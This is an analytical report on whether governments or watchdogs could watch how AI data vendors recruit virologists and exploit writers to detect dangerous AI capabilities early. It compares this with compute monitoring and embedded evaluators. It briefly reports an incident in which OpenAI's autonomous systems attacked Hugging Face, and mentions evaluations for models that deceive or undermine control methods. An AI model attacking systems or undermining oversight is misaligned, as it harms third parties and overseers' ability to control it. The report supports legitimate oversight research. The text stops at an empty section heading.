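# Expert Contractor Recruitment as an Early Warning of Dangerous AI Capabilities

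## How outside experts are hired to train AI models

Companies that develop large AI models pay outside specialists, such as lawyers, physicians, accountants, chemists and programmers, to help train and test the models. The specialists write practice tasks, supply worked answers and draw up criteria for grading a model's attempts. They usually work as contractors, paid by the hour or by the task, and usually find the work through data vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake and Turing, which recruit people to produce data for AI developers. These expert contractors include virologists and people who write software exploits. If a developer must hire such experts before its model can learn a dangerous skill, a government or watchdog that tracked the hiring might find out about the skill before the developer finished the model.

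A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Post-training is everything after that, when the developer teaches the model particular skills and behaviour. Expert contractors mostly work on this stage, which greatly affects how good the model ends up. Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimate in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI got 18 months of improvement from post-training alone, because it built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o.

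The simplest method of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate an expert's complete answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, experts rank several of the model's answers to the same question, and the developer uses the rankings to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. More recently, developers have turned to reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts a task and a grader scores the attempt. The developer then adjusts the model to make successful strategies more likely.

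### From a weakness in the model to a finished task

Developers usually order training data to teach a model a specific skill that it lacks or has only in part. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes how they run experiments, find out what the model still cannot do and go back to the vendor for data to fill the gap. A Chinese account of an interview with Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, gives an example from the oil industry (虎嗅网, *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意*, 2026). A developer notices that its agent (a model that operates software and works through many steps by itself) cannot handle a certain kind of oil-and-gas task. Handshake then looks for people who have done that job and reconstructs the files and programs they work with.

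A profile of Mercor by Contrary Research, an investor's research service, describes the recruitment steps. Applicants pick a listing and sit a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, which goes through their CV and asks follow-up questions. Some roles add a written exercise. Successful applicants then pass an identity check and a background check, sign an agreement on confidentiality and intellectual property, and fill in tax forms. A physician who has passed an assessment need not repeat it for the next compatible project. The vendor therefore knows who each specialist is and which project they have joined before work begins, but the specialist may know much less. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a Chinese profile of the company, reports that some projects run under code names and that their contractors never officially learn who the client is.

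On some of those projects, Mercor splits the contractors into writers and reviewers. A writer drafts a task, which typically consists of a prompt, any files the model will need, and a list of scoring criteria called a rubric. A reviewer approves the task or sends it back. Rubrics in APEX, a benchmark Mercor built to test models on professional work, average 29 criteria per task. Either an expert or another AI model can use the rubric to score answers. Mercor told *TIME* that AI grading on APEX agreed with human reviewers 89% of the time.

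Tasks for agents take more work to build. 周 reports that, for one set of software-repair exercises, engineers wrote 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system logs, buried 10 to 20 lines of fault symptoms among them, and added chat records, monitoring tools and a reference repair. The model has to find the fault and fix it. In most fields, software engineers build the environment, while specialists describe the workflow, write the expected solution and decide what should earn a reward.

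The fullest account of what happens to tasks after delivery comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for the research organisation Epoch AI. The model tries each task many times, and the training works by comparing the attempts. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, the comparison is of no use for training. Several interviewees therefore wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 tries. One suggested discarding a task once the success rate reached about 70%. Developers also include some tasks that the model always fails, because these can become learnable later in the training run. Most useful tasks are slightly harder than those the model already does reliably, so developers keep ordering new ones as the model improves.

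### Why developers moved from cheap labelling to specialists

The older form of this work was data labelling, in which large numbers of people tagged images or sorted text for low pay. In its profile of Surge AI, Contrary Research describes demand shifting from labelled datasets (2020 to 2022) to fine-tuning and human feedback (2022 to 2024), and then to environments for agents. Most labelling firms hire workers in poorer countries for about $5 an hour, whereas in August 2026 Surge's subsidiary Data Annotation advertised $75 to $150 an hour for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance.

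AI companies hire experts partly to get better data. When Surge rechecked a Google dataset of Reddit posts labelled by emotion, it judged 30% of the labels badly wrong, because the original labellers had missed American slang and sarcasm. The larger reason is that the easy training material ran out. Programmers left an unusually complete record of their work online, including automatic tests that check whether code runs correctly. Most professions have no such record. There are plenty of petroleum engineering textbooks, but they do not show how an engineer combines well data, old files and specialist software to decide what to do next. No simple program can check whether a legal analysis has overlooked a serious risk, so someone who knows the law has to write down what a good analysis contains.

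Kannegieter argues in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that Mercor and its closest rivals differ from the older labelling companies because they recruit highly qualified people and turn the way those people work into training material for models. Lord, who sells training tasks and so has a financial interest in the demand, expects it to last because he thinks each better generation of models needs harder tasks.

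### The vendors and their prices

Reliable figures are scarce because most of these companies are private and some are secretive. The table gives Contrary Research's figures as of August 2026. An annualised figure is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Vendor | Revenue | Where its people come from |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2bn, annualised, mid-2026 | Professionals screened by AI interview |
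| Surge AI | $1.2bn in 2024, nothing newer published | More than 1 million labellers and experts |
| Handshake (AI business) | $1bn, annualised, 2026 | A careers network of students and graduates |
| Scale AI | $870m in 2024 | Its own labelling platforms |
| micro1 | $500m, annualised, August 2026 | Vetted specialists |
| Turing | About $300m, annualised | A pool of over 3 million software developers |

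Sources disagree even about past revenue. Kourabi and Patel put Scale's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion. These figures are also gross revenue, most of which the companies pay to contractors. Handshake, for example, keeps roughly $300 million of its $1 billion.

Mercor has grown fastest. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that it took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products are built on). Its leading customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, puts Mercor's annualised revenue at $3 billion by the end of October. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

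Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company's network includes more than five million experts, but far fewer are at work. In May 2026 Mercor disclosed that it had just over 30,000 active contractors a week, who together earned a little more than $14 million a week. That is about $470 each, or five to six hours of work at Mercor's average rate of $85 an hour in late 2025. Many of them evidently do this work on the side, which a scientist can do without leaving a university post or changing anything else that an outsider would notice.

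A few firms dominate the trade. Dagher cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market. That share is hard to check because estimates of the market's size vary widely. Contrary Research reports a conventional estimate of $2.6 billion for 2026 and its own rough calculation of $35 billion to $70 billion. The low figure cannot be right if Sacra's estimate for Mercor alone is close to correct. Still, there are few large vendors and few large customers.

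Developers do switch vendors, though. When Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, several rival developers took their business elsewhere, and a data breach at Mercor in March 2026 briefly drove some of it away again. Surge sells to both Chinese and American developers. Vendors mainly offer fast staffing (one founder said "they have the guys"), but developers can also do without them. OpenAI is building its own human data team, and xAI has advertised for "AI tutors" since its launch. Barber and Denain write that working in-house saves the vendor's margin and keeps training priorities confidential, and that in some fields, such as AI research itself, the developer already employs the experts.

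Their interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000. A replica of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging program, can cost around $300,000, compared with about $20,000 for a simple copy of a website. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Anthropic's leaders reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in one year. A specialist project of 500 tasks at $2,000 each would cost $1 million, a thousandth of that amount. Anyone looking for a project that small in the spending figures would miss it, and would have to look at which specialists the vendor was recruiting.

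### One expert answer, three uses

Knowing which specialists a developer has hired does not reveal what it wants them to do. Mercor gives a harmless example on its Wellfound recruiting page, *Mercor careers*. To improve a model's legal reasoning, the company might recruit thousands of lawyers to design evaluation sets that both "measure and refine" the model's performance.

Suppose one of those lawyers writes a question about whether a tenant may end a lease early, with a full answer and a ten-point rubric that includes a point for citing the right clause and another for working out the notice period. The developer can use her work for capability training, evaluation or safeguard work, and her qualifications, her pay and the job she did are the same in all three cases. In capability training, the model learns by imitating the answer or by being rewarded for each point it earns. For evaluation,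 the developer keeps the question out of training and uses it to test how well the model already does. Safeguard work might involve a client who wants a customer-service assistant that never gives legal advice. The developer then asks the same question and scores the reply with the same rubric, but aims for a score near zero, and gives the lawyer's answer to a filter as an example of what to block.

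An item's use can also change after delivery, since 周 notes that the same item can serve as a test and, after suitable processing, as reinforcement learning material. Vendors do not always know how customers use what they sell. A founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" how customers divide their use of environments between reinforcement learning and producing model solutions. An employee of another start-up guessed that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. That guess covers environments of every kind, mostly for coding and office work, and the ratio could be very different in virology. Vendors also sell safeguard work. Surge, for example, offers red-teaming, in which its contractors try to make a model break its safety rules and then advise on how to fix the weakness.

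### Which capabilities count as dangerous

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own policy for tracking capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to qualify. OpenAI placed nuclear and radiological risks in a second group for further study.

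OpenAI's framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical, for cyberattack. It meant that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so these definitions may change.

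Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A model crosses the higher one, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-funded team could rely on the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. Anthropic thus measures the danger by the experts a model could replace, but a developer may not need to hire those same experts to build such a model.

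A dangerous capability is a skill that would significantly help someone cause mass harm, mainly through biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or cyberattacks. Both companies also track AI that speeds up AI research, but outside recruitment would reveal little about this capability because the relevant experts already work for the developers.

### What makes a signal an early warning

The hiring of experts can give early warning of a dangerous AI capability only if it meets three conditions. People outside the developer must be able to observe the hiring lawfully and at an acceptable cost. The hiring must happen long enough before the capability appears for somebody to act. It must also be more likely when a developer is training a dangerous capability than when it is doing something else.

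Statisticians express the last property as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal in the dangerous case divided by its probability in the ordinary case. If nine in ten projects to train a weapons-related skill involved advertising for virologists, and nine in ten safeguard projects did too, the ratio would be one, and an advertisement would not help anyone tell which kind of project it was for.

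A warning signal should be public, early and unambiguous, and one with only two of these properties can still fail. OpenAI's announcement about Astra was public and unambiguous, but the model already existed. A vendor's project files come earlier and may well show which skill the client asked for, but outsiders cannot read them. A job advertisement is public and early, but it may look the same whether the developer wants to teach a skill, measure it or block it.

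## Three views on watching expert recruitment

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to monitor data vendors' recruitment for early signs of dangerous AI capabilities. Several people have argued for parts of the idea, usually to address a different problem. Researchers who want governments to be able to halt AI development have suggested tracking AI scientists. An advocacy group in Washington wants the US government to monitor data vendors because it worries about foreign influence over them. Safety testers want to work inside AI companies, where they can examine a model directly instead of guessing its capabilities from job adverts.

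### Watching the public traces

The case for watching adverts, pay rates and other public traces of recruitment is that they can appear before a model gains a dangerous skill. A model cannot practise on tasks that nobody has written, so if a skill depends on tasks that only experts can write, those experts must be hired before the model can learn it. Experts in the most dangerous subjects are scarce, so a vendor that needs several of them quickly may have to advertise publicly.

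Early signs matter because a finished model is hard to contain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. The largest openly released models are only about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and no rival government could be sure that the owner had deleted every copy. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers the risk of human extinction from AI unacceptably high, but the argument about copies applies just as well to a model that can help make a weapon.

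Barnett's own plan relies mainly on limiting and monitoring computing power. But algorithms keep improving, and estimates of how much they reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year. A government that monitored only chips would have to track smaller and smaller clusters, which is a reason to look for other things to monitor.

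*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions, including what governments could use to control AI development besides computing power and security. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) suggest some answers in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. Their non-compute monitoring measures include mandatory reports on what models can do, outside evaluations, inspections, auditors based inside the companies, espionage, and protected channels for whistleblowers. They also propose tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for, so that none of them could join a secret project unnoticed. They see no technological obstacle to such tracking, but they think automated auditing by AI systems lacks even a working prototype.

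According to the notes to a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, and probably only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. Governments might be able to follow a large share of a group that small. They could not do the same for everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI, a group the notes put at up to tens of millions. Barnett adds that there are so few top researchers that even a government might find it hard to recruit them into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

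These proposals concern AI researchers employed directly by developers, not the virologists and exploit writers whom vendors hire by the hour. The same reasoning applies to those specialists only if there are as few of them. Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons refers to perhaps a few hundred leading specialists worldwide. If a developer needed people from that group, a watcher could plausibly notice several of them taking similar work. If a competent doctoral student could write the tasks just as well, there would be far too many candidates to follow.

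Outside AI safety, economists already treat job adverts as an early indicator. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) reports that companies with strong AI capability ask for skills in their adverts before official lists of occupations include them. Officials compile those lists from surveys and expert panels, which takes time, so the study suggests monitoring the adverts of technologically advanced firms to keep the lists current. Epoch AI has also studied job adverts in the AI industry. Detecting demand for a weapons-related skill would be harder, because an employer may have reason to hide it, unlike demand for cloud engineers.

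*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, recommends following several leading indicators in real time and comparing them, since each one is imperfect. It points out that major benchmarks often stop being informative within two years of release, because models reach the top of the scale or have seen the questions in training. Recruitment would fit the description of a leading indicator, though it is not among the report's examples, which include the length of task an AI agent can finish alone.

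On this approach, an advert can be useful evidence without being proof. Suppose that a burst of adverts for virologists is three times as likely when a developer is training a dangerous skill as when it is not, and that a second sign is also three times as likely. If the two signs are independent, seeing both is nine times as likely in the dangerous case. Independent signs are hard to find, though. A burst of adverts and a rise in the advertised pay would usually both result from a large client order, so the second would add little to the first. A watcher would do better to combine the adverts with a different kind of evidence, such as a whistleblower's account. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends such human sources, including leaks and interviews, for working out how capable a secret project's systems are.

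Another advantage of public traces is that anyone can examine them without a developer's permission. The usual alternative is to rely on what the developer chooses to disclose. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR published it in June 2026.

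### Asking the vendors

A job advert may reveal very little about what the work is for, but the vendor that placed it knows more. Hovde (2025) makes this point in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Besides delivering datasets, successful vendors work alongside the developer during parts of training and help to build the systems that feed data to the model. They often also supply the software for managing RL environments and evaluations. They can therefore learn a lot about their customers' models and "the specific capabilities they are attempting to improve".

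Vendors that recruit experts are very well placed to give a government early warning. A vendor may even have a written order describing what the model gets wrong. If four American vendors really do hold most of the market, the government would have few companies to question. It could also ask about projects that were never advertised because the vendor had already signed up suitable people.

Hovde wants the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, to monitor the data vendors. The purpose, however, is to protect American AI companies from foreign governments and competitors. Hovde describes three dangers:

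- A foreign investor in an American vendor could get hold of valuable datasets, or of trade secrets that the vendor had picked up from its customers.
- American developers could come to depend on a vendor that a foreign competitor controls. The competitor could then study American capabilities, cut off the supply of data, or slip faulty material into it.
- Foreign competitors could come to dominate the world market, and the US would lose sight of one of the main ingredients of advanced AI.

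To address these dangers, Hovde recommends that BIS work with the Treasury and the other members of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, to build a shared record of the vendors, their investors and their partnerships. Hovde argues that an investment that looks innocent on its own may be part of a foreign government's attempt to corner the market in one kind of training data. Hovde would also require foreign investors in American vendors to notify the committee. Requiring this in every case would take a rule change, but Hovde thinks that under the current rules, official guidance could probably cover vendors whose data trains capabilities relevant to national security or critical infrastructure.

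BIS could use its powers over information and communications technology to block risky deals between foreign-controlled vendors and the American developers they sell to. Hovde also wants the agency to build relationships with American vendors so that it can understand their overseas operations, teach them the export rules and judge whether their more advanced data-management software needs new controls.

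Hovde also sees limits to this approach. American developers need access to as wide a range of data as possible, so they generally need to be free to deal with foreign companies. Much of what American vendors do abroad is outside BIS's authority, although some future datasets may contain technical knowledge that the export rules cover. None of the recommendations would require an American vendor to tell the government that an American developer had ordered a set of virology tasks.

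Even so, the white paper contains most of the argument for asking vendors. Hovde fears that a foreign power that controlled a vendor would learn what American developers can do. By the same reasoning, the US government could learn a great deal about American developers from American vendors, if it had the power to ask and asked the right questions. BIS would have to ask which skills a customer was buying, as well as who owned the vendor and where it operated. Dagher's proposed know-your-customer rule comes closer to this, since it would require vendors to establish who was buying and why.

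### Testing the models

Testing a model is a much more direct way to find out whether it can help make a weapon than tracking whom its developer hires. A developer may recruit virologists and fail to teach its model anything useful, recruit them to build a filter, or end up with a dangerous model without recruiting any. Sarma and colleagues, who favour using many indicators, make a related point about AI that speeds up AI research. They want developers to measure this speedup internally, because outsiders' estimates from indirect signals would be far less reliable.

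AI companies have let outsiders test their models for some time. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that OpenAI does this because independent assessments can check its safety claims and catch things its staff have missed. But a test can be inconclusive. For instance, the result of METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated certain runs.

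Tests also tend to come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that testing the final version could not have caught the trouble behind the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked a company that hosts AI models, because that trouble arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally long before releasing it. People who want to watch recruitment have much the same complaint, that testing the finished model is too late. Apollo proposes putting evaluators inside the company during development, with the same access as employees.

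Anthropic and OpenAI both promised something like this in September 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it would show the information to evaluators and let them report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but the employee-like access it announced was for METR.

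METR's first large report from inside Anthropic shows some of what such access can achieve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, an estimate no outsider could have reached from job adverts.

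However, the public did not see most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. That may be enough for a warning system if the people who receive the warning trust METR.

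OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own checks may have missed, setting its own priorities within that run, and that Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

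Transluce, the fourth assessor, has published the conditions of its work. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited reasoning. They may not publish results about internal-only models, which are the models an early warning would cover. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

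Critics say much the same about the programme as a whole. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Apollo Research's own *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such programmes might achieve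 little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

For dangerous capabilities, what assessors are asked to investigate matters as much as what they can access. OpenAI lists training data among the things assessors may receive, depending on their task. An assessor who could read the tasks that virologists had written, and see whether the developer rewarded the model for solving them or for refusing, would know why the developer had hired the virologists. But OpenAI has assigned its first four assessors to questions about whether models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they did not. It has not asked any of them to check whether a model in training is getting better at virology.

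### The burden on lawful work

Almost all the experts whom vendors recruit are doing ordinary, legal work, and any system for monitoring them would hinder that work to some extent. For example, a virologist might write questions to check that a model refuses to help with dangerous experiments. In a vendor's records, she would look much like a colleague whose questions teach a model virology. If she thought taking the job would put her name on a government list, she might turn it down. The monitoring would then have weakened the developer's safeguard and made its model more dangerous.

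Restricting the scheme to a few sensitive fields would spare the lawyers and accountants, but it would direct all the suspicion at virologists, chemists and security researchers, the people developers most need for safeguard work.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' international authority over AI development. They argue that careful oversight of a few important inputs now would avoid much more intrusive controls later, once dangerous systems were in use. This argument is more convincing for chips than for people, because inspectors can count the chips in a data centre without learning about anyone's private life. The proposal to track researchers is also part of a plan for halting AI development, under which governments would already have agreed to prohibit certain research as too dangerous, but expert contractors are not breaking any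 such agreement.

The burden depends on the method. Reading published adverts places almost no burden on the experts, as long as nobody compiles files on the people who answer them. Compulsory reports from vendors would affect every contractor in the chosen fields. Embedded assessors mostly burden the developer, which has agreed to have them.

### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could check, starting with how much outsiders can see. If adverts usually name the subject, the task and the client, reading them may be enough. If they name only the subject, a watcher would have to ask the vendor. And if vendors often do not know how a customer will use the tasks, only someone with access to the training could find out.

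Recruitment also has to come early enough to be useful. It would give no warning if a model learned a dangerous skill from its general training, or if other AI models wrote the practice tasks. Barnett recognises that plans to track AI researchers have the same weakness, because they would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

If most of the virologists AI developers recruit work on safeguards, most alarms triggered by recruiting virologists will be false. That may be tolerable if an alarm only leads a regulator to call the developer, but not if it stops a training run.

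A developer that knew it was being watched could recruit through personal contacts, hire experts as ordinary employees or use a foreign vendor. It could also refuse to admit assessors, or keep them away from the relevant project. The three approaches differ in how much effort a determined developer would need to defeat them, and in whether a watcher would notice the attempt.

Finally, whoever watches recruitment needs the legal authority to do so. Anyone may read a public advertisement, but a government may need new powers to make vendors hand over their customers' orders and their contractors' names. Anthropic and OpenAI let the assessors in voluntarily, so it is also unclear what a government could do if a developer refused.

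## What job notices reveal and what they leave out

Reading job adverts is the easiest way to watch expert recruitment, but its value depends on how much information the adverts contain. Mercor posts many of its notices publicly. Two are for the specialists who matter most here, people who find and exploit software flaws and biologists who know about dangerous pathogens.

### Two notices for sensitive specialists

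Mercor's *Cybersecurity Research Expert* notice offers $200 to $250 an hour to people with experience in offensive security, which means finding weaknesses in software and working out how to attack them. Mercor wants several credentials from a list that includes the discovery of a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) in a widely used program, rewards from the bug bounty schemes of companies such as Google and Microsoft, a place on a leading hacking-competition team, and a strong understanding of exploit development. The contractors will check AI-written analyses of vulnerabilities, judge whether an attack would work, comment on exploit chains (attacks that combine several flaws) and help build benchmarks.

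Mercor's *Biology Expert (PhD)* notice, whose full title adds "AI Safety", offers $65 to $70 an hour. Applicants need a PhD, finished or in progress, in a life science, and the notice lists virology among eight example fields. Mercor would also like some background in biosecurity, pathogen biology or "gain-of-function considerations". Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and could, for example, make a virus spread more easily. The biologists will write prompts, grade a model's answers for accuracy and proper handling of sensitive content, and sort prompts and conversations into categories.

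| | Security researchers | Biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $200–250 an hour | $65–70 an hour |
| Hours | Part-time, no figure | 15–25 a week, up to 40 |
| Place | Remote | United States |
| Posted | About August 2026 | "2 months ago" |
| Work | Checking analyses, building benchmarks | Writing prompts, grading, classifying |
| Client | Not given | Not given |
| Model | Not given | Not given |
| Number of people wanted | Not given | Not given |
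| Will the work train a model or only test it? | Unclear | Unclear |

Someone monitoring job notices would most like to know whether the work will train a model. The biologists' work seems most likely to be for safeguards, as suggested by the title and the task of sorting conversations, which could supply examples for a filter. The work in the security notice could be for either testing or training, since an expert's verdict on a model's exploit can serve as a test score or a training reward.

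Mercor ends both notices by telling applicants that its projects "focus on training and enhancing AI systems", but it puts the same sentence under its listing for ordinary software engineers. The sentence is just as likely to appear whatever the project is for, so its likelihood ratio is one. In *Biology Expert*, a notice for biology and biophysics researchers, Mercor asks for problems that will both "train and evaluate" models, so a single project can have both purposes.

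Pay is also a poor guide to whether a job requires knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Mercor offers the biophysicists $125 to $225 an hour, two or three times what it offers for the work that touches on gain-of-function. It was also willing to take doctoral students, so the pool of possible recruits was far larger than a few hundred.

Some other notices state more plainly than Mercor's that the employer wants a virologist. ActiveFence's *Freelancer, Virology Expert, GenAI Prompts Review* is for a virologist to write and assess prompts, including some that test a model's safety. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* carried a notice, with a deadline in September 2026, for a virologist in London to lead research on how well advanced AI systems perform on virology tasks.

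### Listings with no project behind them

Mercor later closed the AI safety notice and pointed visitors to its *Biology Expert* listing, which it calls a talent network. The listing stays open "whether or not a matching project is running". Mercor says projects start at short notice, so it keeps one listing open per field instead of posting a new one for each project. Applicants who pass Mercor's usual checks join a pool. When a client needs biologists, Mercor invites suitable people from the pool to a separate listing that gives the rate, the hours and the client. The invitation may come within a week or after several months.

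The public page therefore doesn't have to change when a project begins. The standing listing is also much vaguer than the notice it replaced. It no longer mentions virology, biosecurity or gain-of-function. It describes the work only as grading experimental designs and writing research problems, and gives past rates of $70 to $105 an hour.

In cybersecurity, job notices can obscure even the field that experts are wanted for. Mercor closed a notice headed "Cybersecurity Experts" and now sends visitors to its *Software Engineering Expert* listing, where security engineering comes last in a long list of specialities that begins with web interfaces. Someone who tallied security notices would record a fall, even if Mercor's clients wanted as many security experts as before. In its better-paid notice for offensive security researchers, Mercor calls the work "this project", but the page is also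 labelled "Talent network", so an outsider cannot tell whether a client was waiting. Mercor need not intend to deceive anyone, since keeping a standing pool of experts makes commercial sense for a company that sells fast staffing.

iFeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature about people who train AI models, shows how quickly work at Mercor can start and stop through the experience of a writer it calls "Katya". She found Mercor through a LinkedIn post by a firm called Crossing Hurdles, which promised copywriting at $45 an hour or more and led to a Mercor page. Some weeks after her AI interview, Mercor put her on a project where several hundred people were already writing prompts, model answers and grading criteria. Managers called the customer only "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for. The work stopped two days after she started, and Mercor cancelled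 the project within days. Her next offer came with an onboarding call 45 minutes after she signed the contract, on a Sunday evening.

A project like that can fill up and disappear between two monthly checks of the adverts. The first sign of it may also appear under the name of a recruiter that no watcher tracks. Mercor now promises to name the client to people it invites from the pool, but Katya's experience and the code names that 周 describes suggest it has not always done so.

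### One text, several titles

Job notices are hard to count because the same one can appear under different titles and locations. In 2026 Mercor advertised for a "Biologist (PhD)" at $105 an hour to grade AI-written biology and develop rubrics. Applicants needed a doctorate in biology, microbiology, virology, immunology or a closely related field. The job site Mediabistro ran this text as Mercor's *Virologist*, in San Francisco. Another site ran it as Mercor's *Research Microbiologist* (2026), dated 1 May, with a Washington address. Monster ran it as Mercor's *Microbiologist*, in New York, and at least three more sites ran it as Mercor's *Molecular Biologist*.

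There was only one notice, and an immunologist could have answered it, but a program that counted postings would find six openings in several cities, one of them for a virologist. The job sites may not have created all the titles. The page for the research microbiologist sends applicants to LinkedIn, so somebody probably posted the notice there under that title, perhaps to reach people who search for different words.

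The same title can also cover different jobs. Mercor's *Molecular Biologist* notice on a Canadian site is for a two-month project writing problems in the style of the International Biology Olympiad, at $60 to $80 an hour. Its *Molecular Biologist* notice on PitchMeAI, from late 2025, lists other duties and offers $65 to $85 an hour plus weekly bonuses. Mercor also used the title on the job board of Britain's Royal Society of Biology, for work paid by the task.

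The most telling line in the $105 notice is the requirement that applicants be US persons (roughly, citizens and permanent residents) living in a Five Eyes country (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand). Mercor also preferred people who had read research in "biosecurity-adjacent areas". Together these criteria suggest that the client expected the work to involve something sensitive. But Mercor set no such requirement for the offensive security researchers, whose subject is at least as sensitive, so the lack of one is weak evidence that a job is not sensitive.

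Reposting can also distort the pay. Mercor's *Biology Expert (PhD)*, a copy of the AI safety notice on the recruitment site hackajob, lists "Up to $400,000/ year". A biologist who worked 40 hours a week all year at the top rate of $70 an hour would earn about $146,000. Mercor's *Biology PhD*, a copy on the site Remotive, gives the correct pay rate under a slightly different title.

At least one government already holds some of this material. Canada's public Job Bank published Mercor's *information security analyst* (2026) on 15 June, after taking it from the job site Talent.com. The Job Bank's data fields list one vacancy, on site in Toronto, at $70 an hour. In the text of the notice, Mercor offers remote work at $1,750 to $2,150 per completed task. A civil servant who downloaded only the fields would get the location and pay wrong, and probably the number of people sought, since one vacancy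 looks like a default value. The Job Bank warns that it is not responsible for what partner sites supply.

### What developers advertise themselves

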